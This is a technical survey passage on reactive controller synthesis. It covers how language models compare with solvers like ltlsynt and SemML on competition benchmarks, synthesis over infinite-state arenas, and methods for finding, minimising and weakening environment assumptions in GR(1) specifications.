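The baselines are the scores from the 2025 competition, in which ltlsynt solved 1,297 benchmarks and SemML 1.0 solved 1,295. Before receiving any feedback, GPT-5.5 solved more benchmarks than either tool.

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to four changes: unrealizable specifications, Verilog, feedback and more reasoning. Feedback can't be the main reason, since it added only 75 solutions for GPT-5.5 and 162 for Gemini. Reasoning had a much larger effect. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 benchmarks with reasoning switched off, and for both models the number solved rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working on a problem).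 The newer models may also be better. Because the model, the reasoning setting and the output language all changed between the studies, their results don't show how much each contributed.

The output language probably matters most for the large benchmarks in a family. One benchmark in *Natural Synthesis* specifies a detector that must signal once all of 27 clients have reported since the last signal. A correct controller has to remember which clients have reported, and 27 clients give about 134 million combinations. A solver that lists states one by one has to list them all, but a Verilog controller can keep this record in a single 27-bit register and takes fewer than 20 lines. On 57 benchmarks of this kind, each at the largest size in the competition, the best conventional tools solved 19 and Gemini solved about 38.

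Some of the comparisons in *Natural Synthesis* are less fair than they look. Its results table lists GPT-5's earlier score as 229 out of 1,586, but Egolf and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 433 benchmarks, so its success rate was 53%, not 14%. The conventional baseline has also improved. SemML 2.0's 1,375 circuits would cut GPT-5.5's lead from 170 to 92, and SemML 2.0 had only half the competition's time limit. The study measures the models' effort in reasoning tokens, not minutes, so it doesn't establish which approach is more efficient. The benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers removed names and comments from the files, which makes recall harder but doesn't rule it out.

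Even so, a lead of 92 benchmarks is large when the tools differ by only a few hundred. By May 2026, language models with a checker could solve more of the competition's benchmarks than any conventional solver had.

### Correct by construction, or correct after a check

A synthesis algorithm derives every controller it returns from a winning strategy, so the controller is correct by construction. A language model's answer comes with no such guarantee. In the AIGER test of Egolf and colleagues, more than half of the 343 circuits GPT-5 returned were unusable, because 145 had syntax errors and another 48 broke the specification. But an answer that a model checker has verified against every input sequence has the same guarantee as a solver's controller.

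Such a check has to rule out some trivial ways of passing. An SMV program can reach a state with no next step. If all its runs end this way, it passes because it has no infinite traces that could violate the formula. Egolf and colleagues used nuXmv to confirm that every state has a successor, and they separately checked that each SMV program was deterministic. The check can also run out of time, as it did for 41 of GPT-5's SMV answers. The 42 unconfirmed controllers from ltlsynt are still supported by a proof that its algorithm is correct, but no such proof supports GPT-5's 41 answers.

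The guarantee of correctness by construction applies to the synthesis algorithm, but the program that implements it may have bugs. Jacobs and colleagues list an early version of ltlsynt with a faulty determinization method, which its developers later removed. Such bugs are a good reason to check the circuits that solvers produce, too.

With enough time and memory, a solver always finds either a controller or a proof that none exists. Checking a language model's answers doesn't provide this guarantee. The model can fail any number of times on a realizable specification, so its failures don't prove that no controller exists. To show that a specification is unrealizable, it must produce a counterstrategy that passes the same kind of check. GPT-5.5 did this for 752 of the 1,392 benchmarks it solved at the first attempt.

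### When the data are numbers

Even a solver loses this advantage when the game has infinitely many states. All the tools above work with true-or-false variables, but robots and programs often use numbers with no fixed limit. In synthesis modulo theories, a specification can contain statements from another theory, such as "the battery level is at least twice the distance" from arithmetic.

Suppose the courier is in a corridor of unknown length, at some whole-number distance x from the dock, and each move towards the dock lowers x by one. A person can see by induction that the courier can reach the dock from any distance, but the attractor computation starts with x = 0, adds x = 1, then x = 2, and never finishes. No algorithm can always find such an inductive argument. Counters that a program can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough to simulate any computer, so an algorithm that solved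 every game of this kind would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025) identifies the central difficulty as determining when repeated behaviour ends in a desired state if the number of steps has no bound.

That paper describes the method behind a tool called sweap, and *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) presents the tool's current version. The tool replaces the numbers with a finite set of facts about them and gives the resulting game to SemML or Strix. For the corridor, the only fact might be whether x is 0. When the robot moves from somewhere in the corridor, the finite game lets the environment choose whether the robot has now arrived, since either is possible. This gives the environment at least as much freedom as it has in the real game, so any controller that wins the finite game also wins the real one.

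If the environment wins the finite game, its strategy may depend on the extra freedom that game gives it. Here the environment wins by answering "not there yet" forever, which no actual distance allows. Earlier tools responded by adding more facts, such as whether x is at most 1 or at most 2, but the environment can always give the same answer from further away. sweap instead checks whether the repeated behaviour must end and, if so, adds an assumption that rules out repeating it forever. In this case, the assumption is that if the robot keeps moving towards the dock and doesn't keep moving back, x eventually falls into a lower range. sweap adds many assumptions of this kind before the first attempt. It also uses fewer bits to store ranges. The facts x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 divide the number line into four ranges, which sweap stores in two bits where earlier tools used three.

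Azzopardi and colleagues tested sweap on 266 problems involving whole numbers, with a limit of 10 minutes and 64 GiB of memory. It solved 223, and Issy, the main competing tool, solved 176. sweap's score counts the better of two runs on each problem, one of which uses a reversed form of the finite game that mainly helps to prove that no controller exists. But sweap had the harder job on unrealizable problems, because it had to produce a counterstrategy and Issy only had to give a verdict. In its default setup, sweap needs at least 40 GiB of memory, more than the 4 to 6 GiB that Issy's developers allowed in their own comparisons.

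The problems that synthesis tools can solve are still small. For example, sweap solves the one- and two-dimensional versions of a benchmark called rep-reach-obst in about 5 and 11 seconds, but doesn't solve the six-dimensional version within 10 minutes.

Unbounded numbers also arise when a designer wants one controller for every size of a problem. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must keep visiting both ends of a track while the wind pushes it up to one step either way. The specification assumes that the wind blows in each direction infinitely often, because a constant headwind could cancel every move. The paper's method solves the problem for a few short tracks, generalizes these solutions into one program, and tries to prove that it works for every length. The proof needs a quantity that keeps falling until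 the robot reaches its goal, such as the remaining distance. If the proof fails, the method adds the failing length to the examples and repeats the process, which may never terminate.

Language models can also write general programs of this kind. In *Natural Synthesis*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each produced programs for about 35 of 57 families without feedback, but the researchers could check these only at particular sizes, up to the largest in the competition. Passing a check proves that a program is correct at that size, but is only partial evidence that it works at larger sizes. A successful proof by Maderbacher and Bloem's method covers every size.

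## When no controller exists: finding the reason and adding assumptions

When a synthesis tool proves that no controller can meet a specification, it normally outputs only the word "unrealizable", which doesn't show the designer what to change. The guarantees may conflict with one another, the controller may lack a sensor or actuator that the task requires, or the specification may let the environment do things that the real environment never does.

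The designer can narrow down the reason with two quick checks. If no trace satisfies the guarantees, the guarantees contradict each other, and the only assumption that would help is one that no environment could obey. If some traces do satisfy them, the designer can solve the game again with a more capable controller. For example, the courier's lamp had to show one step ahead whether the door would be open, which a robot could easily do with a sensor that reports the door's next position.

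Often several repairs would work. If a courier faces a door that may stay shut forever, the designer can require it to visit fewer rooms, give it a way to open the door, or assume that the door keeps opening. The game itself doesn't determine which repair to choose. Research on automatic repair has mostly looked for assumptions to add, so its methods suit specifications whose guarantees and hardware are already right.

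### Reading a counterstrategy

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) uses the example of a controller that grants access to a shared resource. The environment sets two signals, request (r) and clear (c), and the controller sets two others, grant (g) and valid (v). The specification has no assumptions and four guarantees, with short names added here.

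| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | G(r → X F g) | a grant follows every request at some later step |
| Pause | G((c ∨ g) → X ¬g) | there is no grant in the step after a clear or a grant |
| Mask | G(c → ¬v) | the valid signal is off during a clear |
| Repeat | GF(g ∧ v) | valid grants occur infinitely often |

The specification is unrealizable, and the tool's counterstrategy is to hold both r and c high forever. Mask then keeps v low forever, so Repeat fails.

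The solver computes a counterstrategy, which is a winning strategy for the environment, from the game that the controller lost. In a GR(1) game, the environment wins a run if all the assumed conditions keep recurring while at least one of the controller's goals eventually stops recurring. This is a Rabin condition. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) describes a specification language and tool set that computes counterstrategies by solving the corresponding Rabin game. The result is a finite machine in which each state fixes the environment's next input and the controller's output determines the next state. Every run of the machine satisfies the assumptions and violates a guarantee.

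A counterstrategy that holds two signals high is easy to understand, but others can be too large for a person to follow. Spectra therefore also produces a smaller, symbolic version that an engineer can step through interactively. This version is annotated with invariants, conditions that show how the environment forces the violation.

### Isolating the guarantees to blame

Spectra can also compute an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together but that becomes realizable if the designer drops any one of them. It finds the core with DDmin, a procedure programmers use to shrink a failing test case. Applied to the four guarantees above, DDmin would first test half of them, Answer and Pause. These are unrealizable together because a constant clear blocks every grant, leaving requests unanswered. DDmin would then test Answer and Pause separately, find that each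 is realizable, and return the pair as the core.

This specification has two other cores, Pause with Repeat and Mask with Repeat. DDmin reports only one of the three cores, and which one depends on the order of the guarantees in the file. If a designer drops Answer in response to the reported core, the specification is still unrealizable. A designer would have to drop at least two of the four guarantees to remove all three conflicts. But the environment defeats each pair by holding c high, which suggests that the specification needs an assumption about the clear signal.

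### The repair loop

Alur and colleagues automate the search for such an assumption.

1. Solve the game. If the controller loses, compute a counterstrategy.
2. Find statements that are true of every run of the counterstrategy. The algorithm looks for three kinds: "eventually p forever" (FG p), "p at some point" (F p), and "p at some point and q one step later" (F(p ∧ X q)).
3. Negate them. This gives GF ¬p, G ¬p and G(p → X ¬q), which are forms that GR(1) accepts as assumptions. An environment that obeys one of these can't follow the counterstrategy, because every run of the counterstrategy breaks it.
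4. Discard candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, add each of the others in turn, and solve the game again. Wherever the controller still loses, go back to step 1, up to a search depth that the designer sets.

The designer also chooses which variables the candidates may mention. Fewer variables give simpler assumptions, but these tend to restrict the environment more.

In the example, r is high forever under the first counterstrategy, so one candidate assumption is GF ¬r, which means that the request signal is low infinitely often. Adding it doesn't help, because the request signal isn't what prevents a controller from existing. The new counterstrategy keeps c high in all four of its states and lowers r in only one, which the environment revisits infinitely often.

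This second counterstrategy suggests the assumption GF ¬c, which says that the clear signal is low infinitely often. That also fails, because the environment can alternate c between high and low. Mask forbids a valid signal when c is high, and Pause forbids a grant when c is low because c was high one step earlier. The controller can therefore never issue a valid grant.

The algorithm goes on to find several sets of assumptions that make the specification realizable, and Alur and colleagues show three. Two effectively ban the clear signal, which makes the controller's task easy but probably isn't what the designer meant. The third consists of GF ¬r, G(¬c ∨ r) and G(¬r → X ¬c). Under these assumptions, the request signal is low infinitely often, and whenever it is low, the clear signal is low in that step and the next. The controller withholds its grant in the first step and issues a valid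 one in the second.

A weaker assumption would be enough, namely that the clear signal is low for two steps in a row infinitely often, written GF(¬c ∧ X ¬c). The controller can issue a valid grant whenever the clear signal is low and neither a clear nor a grant occurred one step earlier. No weaker assumption about the inputs could work, because every valid grant needs two consecutive steps with the clear signal low. The loop can't generate this assumption because each of its GF candidates covers only one step. The designer would have to add a variable that records whether the clear signal was high in the previous step.

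Alur and colleagues also tried the loop on two larger examples. In the first, a lift serving three floors may go up only if someone has pressed a button, and an added guarantee requires it to visit every floor infinitely often. The environment wins by never pressing a button, so the algorithm proposes assuming either that someone presses a button infinitely often or that every step without a request is followed by a step with one. In the second, they deleted a known assumption from a specification of ARM's AMBA bus, that the "ready" signal is high infinitely often. The loop recovered it after one five-state counterstrategy and five candidate assumptions. It also proposed an alternative under which one of the request signals stays low from the second step on. A full search to depth two went through five counterstrategies, the largest with 25 states.

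The search is sound but not complete. Any refinement it returns makes the specification realizable, but the search may find none within the chosen depth even if one exists.

### Removing superfluous assumptions

The loop only adds assumptions, so early guesses stay in the result even if a later one makes them unnecessary. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, show this on the same protocol, with GF ¬r already assumed. An older method for generating candidates first proposes GF ¬c and, when that fails, adds G(¬v → X ¬c), which allows a clear only in the step after a valid signal. This second assumption is sufficient without GF ¬c, because the controller can keep v low until the clear signal has been low for long enough, and then issue a valid grant.

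The algorithm by Cavezza and colleagues records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes. Each time the search adds an assumption, the algorithm deletes any older one that is now redundant because the other assumptions together exclude all the same counterstrategies. In their example, three assumptions together exclude four counterstrategies. A new assumption, added to exclude a fifth, also excludes three of the first four, which makes two of the three old assumptions redundant.

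On common benchmarks, the algorithm consistently found shorter solutions and explored more candidates. But solutions are rarer among minimal sets, so in some cases the search found fewer of them in the time available. A hybrid version compensates for this. The sets are also minimal only with respect to the counterstrategies computed so far. A short list of assumptions is easier to check than a long one, but it isn't necessarily more plausible. For example, G(¬v → X ¬c) restricts how the environment reacts to the controller's own signal, which a designer may find harder to justify than an assumption about the clear signal alone.

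### Computing assumptions from the game graph

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute an assumption directly from the game graph instead of guessing candidates. They want one that restricts the environment as little as possible, but a single weakest assumption may not exist. Suppose a robot must either keep its lamp on until the east door opens or keep it off until the west door opens. Assuming that the east door eventually opens is sufficient, and so is assuming that the west door does. Assuming only that at least one of them eventually opens is weaker, but it isn't sufficient, because the robot has to set its lamp before it knows which door will open. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, links the weakest assumptions to particular kinds of strategy. The kind depends on whether the assumption may restrict only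 inputs or must be one that the environment can ensure.

Hand-written assumptions can also be off by a single step. Chatterjee and colleagues came across the Answer and Pause rules in a hardware specification that had been hard to debug. Their controller moves first. The assumption G(r → F ¬c) requires the clear signal to be low at some point from each request onwards. This is too weak, because the signal can be low only at the moment of the request. If the controller grants the request in the next step, the environment can make a second request in that same step, with c still low, and then clear forever. If the controller waits, the environment can start clearing immediately. Adding the operator X, to get G(r → X F ¬c), makes the assumption sufficient.

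Chatterjee and colleagues find a weak assumption systematically by splitting the problem into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part uses the cooperative winning region, the set of states from which the controller and the environment could satisfy the specification by working together. Any environment move that leaves this region makes success impossible, so the assumption forbids exactly those moves. They prove that this is the unique smallest safety assumption that deals with the safety part of the specification without ruling out moves after which that part could still hold. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the game graph.

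Suppose the courier robot must visit distance 3 infinitely often without being stranded. This task is unrealizable because any step may use two units of charge, so a full battery of 8 units gives the robot a safe range of only 2. With a cooperative environment, every step would use one unit, so the cooperative winning region consists of the 35 states in which the charge is at least the distance to the dock. The assumption forbids the environment from using two units on a step if that would leave the robot with less charge than its distance to the dock. On a direct trip to distance 3 and back, at most two of the six steps may then use two units.

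For the liveness part, the algorithm chooses a set of "fair" environment moves. If the environment gets infinitely many chances to make a fair move, it must make that move infinitely often. To test whether a set is sufficient, Chatterjee and colleagues make some of the environment's moves random, because a random choice repeated forever takes each option infinitely often with probability 1.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. A locally minimal set is easier to find. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a sufficient set where removing any element makes the specification unrealizable again. For goals of the form "visit these states infinitely often", finding such a set takes polynomial time.

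Alur and colleagues object that finding the smallest set of forbidden or fair moves produces an assumption in the form of an automaton, which may have no equivalent LTL formula and may be hard for a designer to understand. Their own loop is somewhat less general, but it produces short formulas that a person can check.

### Adequately permissive assumptions

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, replaced the search for a smallest assumption with a different criterion. Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, develops this work further. For a specification Φ, an assumption Ψ is adequately permissive if it meets three conditions:

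- It is sufficient: under Ψ, the controller can force Φ from every state in the cooperative winning region.
- It is implementable: from every state, the environment can enforce Ψ whatever the controller does.
- It is permissive: every trace that satisfies Φ also satisfies Ψ.

The assumption that the door is open infinitely often meets all three conditions for the courier that must keep visiting both rooms. It is permissive because the courier can't do this unless the door keeps opening. GF(¬c ∧ X ¬c) also meets all three for the resource controller. The third refinement that Alur and colleagues found, GF ¬r, isn't permissive. If the request signal stays high forever and the clear signal stays low, the controller can meet all four guarantees even though GF ¬r is false.

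Permissiveness matters most when the environment is another component that someone still has to design. An assumption about that component becomes part of its specification. If the assumption excludes some workable ways of cooperating, the other component may be unable to meet its own goals, even though the two could have succeeded together. Nayak gives a small game in which this happens.

Nayak builds these assumptions from restrictions on individual environment moves, which are edges in the game graph.

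| Building block | Formula | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe edge e | G ¬e | a step never uses two units if the robot has only just enough charge to get home |
| Co-live edge e | FG ¬e | the robot must eventually stay in room B for good, and passers-by push it out only finitely often |
| Live group H | GF (source of H) → GF H | if the robot waits in room A infinitely often, the door opens infinitely often while it is there |

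A live group can contain several edges, but the environment has to take only one of them infinitely often. Suppose the courier alternates forever between an east door and a west door, which both lead to room B. The fair moves of Chatterjee and colleagues would require one particular door, or both, to keep opening. A live group containing both openings requires only that the robot find one or the other open infinitely often. Parity games also need conditional live groups, which apply only if the play visits certain other states infinitely often.

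The algorithm first computes the cooperative winning region and marks as unsafe every environment move that leaves it. If the goal is to visit a target infinitely often, the algorithm then works outwards from the target, as in the attractor computation. It adds no assumption where the controller can force progress by itself. Where the controller is stuck, it makes the environment moves that lead closer to the target a live group and continues from there.

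For the goal of visiting room B infinitely often, the set starts with the states in room B. It then adds the state where the robot is in room A and sees an open door, because the robot can drive through. The robot can't open the door itself, so the door's opening becomes a live group. The resulting assumption is weaker than "the door is open infinitely often", since it allows the door to stay shut forever once the robot has settled in room B.

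The whole computation takes O(n⁴) time for a parity game with n states. Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the fewest fair moves, which made their problem NP-hard. Nayak drops that requirement, so the algorithm can rely on cooperative games, which are easier to solve than adversarial ones.

Nayak tested a tool called SImPA on 230 parity games from the SYNTCOMP collection, with a limit of one hour per game, and compared it with GIST, which implements the method of Chatterjee and colleagues.

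| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Games that timed out | 0 | 59 |
| Games that ended without an assumption | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. The original GIST was no longer available, so the comparison used a reimplementation whose changed stopping rule should make it faster than the original. The two tools also solve different problems, because GIST tries to keep its set of moves small. The 20 failures occurred because no set of unsafe and fair edges is sufficient in some games, for example when the environment must eventually stop making a certain move.

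In another test, an arbiter shares a resource between two clients. SImPA took 0.01 seconds and GIST took 6.44. The usual hand-written assumption includes a rule that once a client requests the resource, it must keep requesting it until it gets it. SImPA's assumption uses only live groups, so a client can withdraw its request for a while as long as the clients' behaviour eventually allows progress.

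### Nothing in the game shows that the assumption is true

All of these methods take a specification and return an assumption that makes the game winnable, but they use no information about the real environment beyond what the designer wrote down. The same specification can describe a building whose doors open all day and one whose doors are welded shut, so the algorithm returns "the door is open infinitely often" for both. It selects that assumption because it makes the game winnable, which isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

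The lift example shows how this can mislead a designer. Alur and colleagues consider it more reasonable to assume that someone presses a button infinitely often than that every idle step is followed by a request. But both assumptions are claims about how people will use the lift, and the designer has a reason to make them only because they added a guarantee about visiting every floor. It might be better to let the lift move without a request, but the algorithm can't find this fix because it searches only for assumptions.

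Alur and colleagues leave it to the user to check that each assumption fits the intended design. Bloem and colleagues recommend being especially sceptical about components that involve physical interaction or human operators. Nayak mentions a typical assumption of this kind, that workers stay out of an industrial robot's workspace while it is operating. A synthesis algorithm that relies on this assumption need not produce a controller that stops the robot when a worker walks in.

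Weaker assumptions reduce the problem, because they hold wherever stronger ones do. A permissive assumption that mentions only inputs also has the advantage that, if it turns out to be false, no controller could have met the whole specification with those inputs. But another controller might still have met some of the guarantees, while the synthesized one need not meet any of them once the assumption has failed.

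Solving the game shows that the robot can reach distance 3 and return if the battery assumption holds, meaning that at most two of its six steps use two units. If each step has only a one in a hundred chance of using two units, the assumption almost never fails. If thick carpet covers two of the three stretches of corridor, four steps use two units, and the robot is stranded on its first trip. The game doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so someone has to measure the corridor.

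The objection no longer holds when the designer also controls the environment. If the environment is a second robot, its developers can treat the assumption as a guarantee and synthesize a controller that enforces it.

### Learning specifications from traces

Recorded behaviour could provide some of the missing evidence. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1Mine, a tool that learns assumptions and guarantees from examples of good and bad behaviour. The tool fixes the overall shape of a GR(1) formula, then uses a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of constraints, to fill in the individual conditions. The search starts with single-variable conditions and tries more complex ones if these don't fit the examples. Assumptions about what happens infinitely often can mention only inputs, and guarantees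 of this kind can mention only outputs.

Kouteili and colleagues tested GR1Mine on 60 GR(1) specifications and 60 from SYNTCOMP that lie outside GR(1), with a limit of three minutes each. They mainly compared it with ATLAS, a tool that learns general LTL formulas.

| | GR1Mine | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| GR(1) specifications | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Other specifications | 38 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Realizable formulas | 98 of 98 | 39 of 51 |

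The unrealizable formulas arise because ATLAS doesn't separate assumptions from guarantees. In one case it learned that a certain sender eventually makes a request, which a synthesis tool treats as something the controller must cause. GR1Mine can use that fact only as an assumption.

These results don't answer the objection, because the traces didn't come from a running system. For each benchmark, Kouteili and colleagues generated 20 good and 20 bad traces, each six steps long. They built half of the traces from the known specification to satisfy its assumptions. The other half were random and often violated them. The experiment therefore tests whether the tool can find a formula that separates two sets of examples, not whether the learned assumptions describe a real environment.

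The learning rule requires every bad trace to satisfy the learned assumptions and break a guarantee, but it allows a good trace to violate the assumptions. Suppose a cleaning trolley kept passing in every run in which the courier robot failed to keep visiting room B, and never appeared in the successful runs. The formula "if the trolley passes infinitely often, the robot visits room B infinitely often" separates the two sets perfectly, even though its assumption was false in every successful run. A controller synthesized from this formula doesn't have to visit room B if no trolley passes.

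A more direct way to use data is to check an assumption proposed by one of the repair methods against logs of the environment. This works for safety assumptions but not for liveness assumptions such as "the door is open infinitely often", which no finite log can refute. GR1Mine avoids this problem by using traces that end in a loop and treating the loop as repeating forever, but a log from a real building doesn't come with such a loop.

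The designer can instead make a stronger assumption that can be disproved from a log, for example that the door opens at least once every ten minutes. A month of logs without a violation would then be statistical evidence for the assumption, but that evidence would depend on the conditions in which the logs were recorded. People may treat the door differently once a robot is waiting at it, so the assumption may turn out to be false once the controller is in use.

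## Weakening assumptions that the world has broken

A specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees" holds automatically once an assumption has failed, so it no longer constrains the controller. In their survey of ways to handle assumptions, Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for at most about 100 planes arriving at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a controller that stops serving planes altogether still satisfies the specification. Ignoring the extra plane or serving every plane slightly late would be better, but the specification treats all three responses as equally correct.

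A synthesis tool may produce the bad response by accident. For instance, a tool that searches for a small circuit can save gates by ignoring every request after the violation. GR(1) tools usually interpret the implication more strictly, requiring the controller to keep its safety guarantees until the environment first breaks a safety assumption. After that, the controller is just as unconstrained as under the looser interpretation.

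Suppose the courier robot has a battery of 8 units and its designer assumes that every step uses one unit. The robot's first step away from its dock uses two, which leaves it at distance 1 with 6 units, easily enough to drive home. But because the assumption has failed, a controller that drives on to distance 4 and strands the robot there also satisfies the formula.

The designer can avoid this by assuming less, at the price of a shorter range.

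| Assumption about a trip from the dock and back | Safe range | Most charge such a trip can use |
|---|---|---|
| Every step uses one unit | 4 | 8 |
| At most one step uses two units | 3 | 7 |
| None (any step may use two units) | 2 | 8 |

### Building in slack before deployment

A designer can delete an assumption if the specification stays realizable without it. This is seldom possible, because designers tend to add assumptions only when they need them. Bloem and colleagues describe a finer method by Ufuk Topcu and others, which weakens the safety assumptions of a GR(1) specification in much smaller steps than a person would. For the courier, the method could weaken "every step uses one unit" to the assumption already computed from the game graph, that no step uses two units if that would leave the robot with too little charge to get home. The new controller keeps all its guarantees in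 every situation that the old assumption excluded and the new one allows.

Rüdiger Ehlers and Topcu instead limited how often the environment may break an assumption. A controller is k-resilient if it meets its guarantees whenever at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. On its trips to distance 3, for example, the courier can withstand two steps that use two units each, and then needs at most four steps without a violation to return to the dock and a full battery. If resilience against violations of every assumption is impossible, the method lists the best available combinations.

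Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, point out that Ehlers and Topcu's definition also requires the violations to stop eventually. The definition therefore doesn't cover a fault that keeps coming back.

*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) measures slack state by state. It studies games with occasional unmodeled disturbances, and grades each state by how many of them the controller can withstand from there. A courier at distance 3 with 5 units can withstand two expensive steps on its way home. With 6 units it can withstand any number, because even three expensive steps use only 6. The winning region computed earlier, with no assumption about the battery, consists of the states from which the controller can withstand any number of disturbances. The grades also rank the states outside that region, which all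 count equally as losing in the ordinary game.

Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, let the designer choose a condition on which violations the controller must tolerate, such as at most k in the last b steps. The controller must meet its guarantee whenever this condition holds, which they call hard robustness. A weaker condition gives a more robust controller, so they advise using the weakest one that is still realizable. When even this condition fails, their tool aims for soft robustness by choosing, from the outputs that preserve hard robustness, those that meet the guarantee most often over the next several steps, averaged over all possible inputs.

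In tests on a bus arbiter, soft robustness greatly improved average performance on random inputs. But some controllers with the same average kept the guarantee on different sets of inputs, so the average alone couldn't determine which was better. The average also treats all inputs as equally likely, which is another assumption about the environment.

### Small violations, small failures

Some violations make it impossible to keep every guarantee. Bloem and colleagues describe an arbiter that must grant each of two requests immediately but never grant both at once, on the assumption that the two requests never coincide. If they coincide, any response breaks a guarantee. The sensible response is to ignore one request and then carry on as normal, but a controller that ignores all later requests is equally correct.

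Robust synthesis rules out the second controller by tying the size of the failure to the size of the violation. The simplest measure counts the steps in which the environment breaks an assumption and the steps in which the controller breaks a guarantee, and the algorithm minimizes the worst-case ratio of failures to violations. In the arbiter example, each double request forces one bad step, so the best possible ratio is one. A controller that stops serving requests altogether can fail an unlimited number of times after a single violation.

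This count doesn't work for liveness properties, because no particular step violates "the door is open infinitely often". One alternative is to count how many properties fail. Counting bad steps also treats all failures as equally serious unless the designer weights them. Ignoring a request and granting both requests at once each count as one bad step, even if granting both would corrupt data on the bus. Bloem and colleagues also object that a controller optimized for the worst case need not do better when the environment is helpful.

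### Stacks of controllers

A designer can also prepare several controllers, each with its own assumptions, and switch between them. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a warehouse where robots collect products from storage slots and deliver orders.

| Tier | Goal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep delivering complete orders | Every product is eventually in stock, the slots report stock correctly and don't jam, and the robot gets wherever it needs to go |
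| 2 | Keep delivering orders with at least one product in stock | The same, but for only one product and one slot |
| 1 | Keep moving supplies into storage | The robot moves reliably between the supply area and the slots |

A tier below these permits every action and guarantees nothing. A monitor compares events with each tier's model and disables any tier whose model no longer fits. The highest enabled tier controls the robot. If the slots start to jam, the warehouse falls back to storing supplies until an engineer arrives. D'Ippolito and colleagues call this graceful degradation. The system can later try to build a new controller for the lowest disabled tier, starting from an estimate of the current state. If it succeeds, the tier returns to use without a restart.

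Falling back works only if the higher controller hasn't already done something that prevents the lower one from working. D'Ippolito and colleagues therefore require that a controller never do anything the controllers below it would not do. Making the higher goal include the lower one isn't enough, because two controllers can achieve the same goal in incompatible ways. The requirement can also make a stack impossible to build even when a controller exists for each tier separately.

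The requirement can limit how far the courier robot travels. If the lowest working tier guarantees, with no assumption about the battery, that the robot is never stranded, its controller never drives beyond distance 2. No controller above it may do so either, however good the conditions. To let the top tier reach distance 4, the designer has to accept a lower tier that guarantees less than a safe return, such as a radio call for help.

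### Repairing the specification at run time

All these methods need someone to decide before deployment which violations to prepare for. In *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023) instead wait for a violation, then use the trace that broke the specification to change it.

1. Weaken the broken assumptions until they allow the observed trace.
2. Check whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, synthesize a new controller and stop.
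3. If not, compute a counterstrategy and weaken the guarantees so that its behaviour no longer violates them. Check again, and repeat until the specification is realizable.

A learning program proposes the weaker formulas by searching for logical rules consistent with examples, and a synthesis tool checks them. Alur and colleagues also used counterstrategies in a loop, but they added assumptions and kept the guarantees fixed. Here the assumptions have already failed, so the guarantees may have to be weakened too. The process always ends, because a finite set of variables allows only finitely many weakenings, but in the worst case it leaves no guarantees. On benchmarks from the literature, Buckworth and colleagues found a realizable specification in almost all cases.

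The mine pump described earlier illustrates the repair steps. Its two main guarantees are the water rule, G(highwater → X pump), and the methane rule, G(methane → X ¬pump), which is meant to prevent an explosion. Suppose the sensors report high water and methane together, which the specification assumes never happens. The first step deletes this assumption because it has been violated. The second step shows that the guarantees are unrealizable, because the environment can raise both signals at once, and the pump would then have to be both on and off.

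The third step could delete a guarantee, but Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show how much that loses. Without the methane rule, synthesis gives a controller that pumps all the time, and without the water rule, it gives one that never pumps. Weakening the water rule to

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

is much better. It changes what the controller must do only when both signals are high, and the methane rule survives intact.

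Often the specification can be repaired without changing its guarantees. In a bus arbiter, an outside party can lock the bus, and the arbiter may not grant access while it is locked. The specification assumes that the bus is never locked. After one locked step, the older method of Buckworth and colleagues deletes both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. It would be enough to assume instead that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, because the arbiter could then wait for it to unlock and keep every guarantee. The older method misses this repair because its repairs don't include changing "always" to "infinitely often".

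### Which repair is best?

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel search for many repairs and rank them. They prefer stronger guarantees and, between repairs with the same guarantees, stronger assumptions. The second preference is the opposite of the usual advice. They hold it because one surprising trace is little evidence of what else the environment may do, so a repair that weakens the assumptions more than the trace requires may allow for the wrong behaviours. If the environment then does something else unexpected, assumptions weak enough to cover both those behaviours and the new one may make the guarantees unrealizable, even though a different first repair would have kept them realizable.

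A stronger assumption is also likely to fail sooner, and each failure leaves the controller unconstrained until the next repair. The recommended repair for the arbiter assumes that the bus is unlocked infinitely often and that it is never locked while anyone is requesting or receiving access. The first condition is sufficient for all the guarantees, so the second is unnecessary. The second also fails the first time someone locks the bus during a request.

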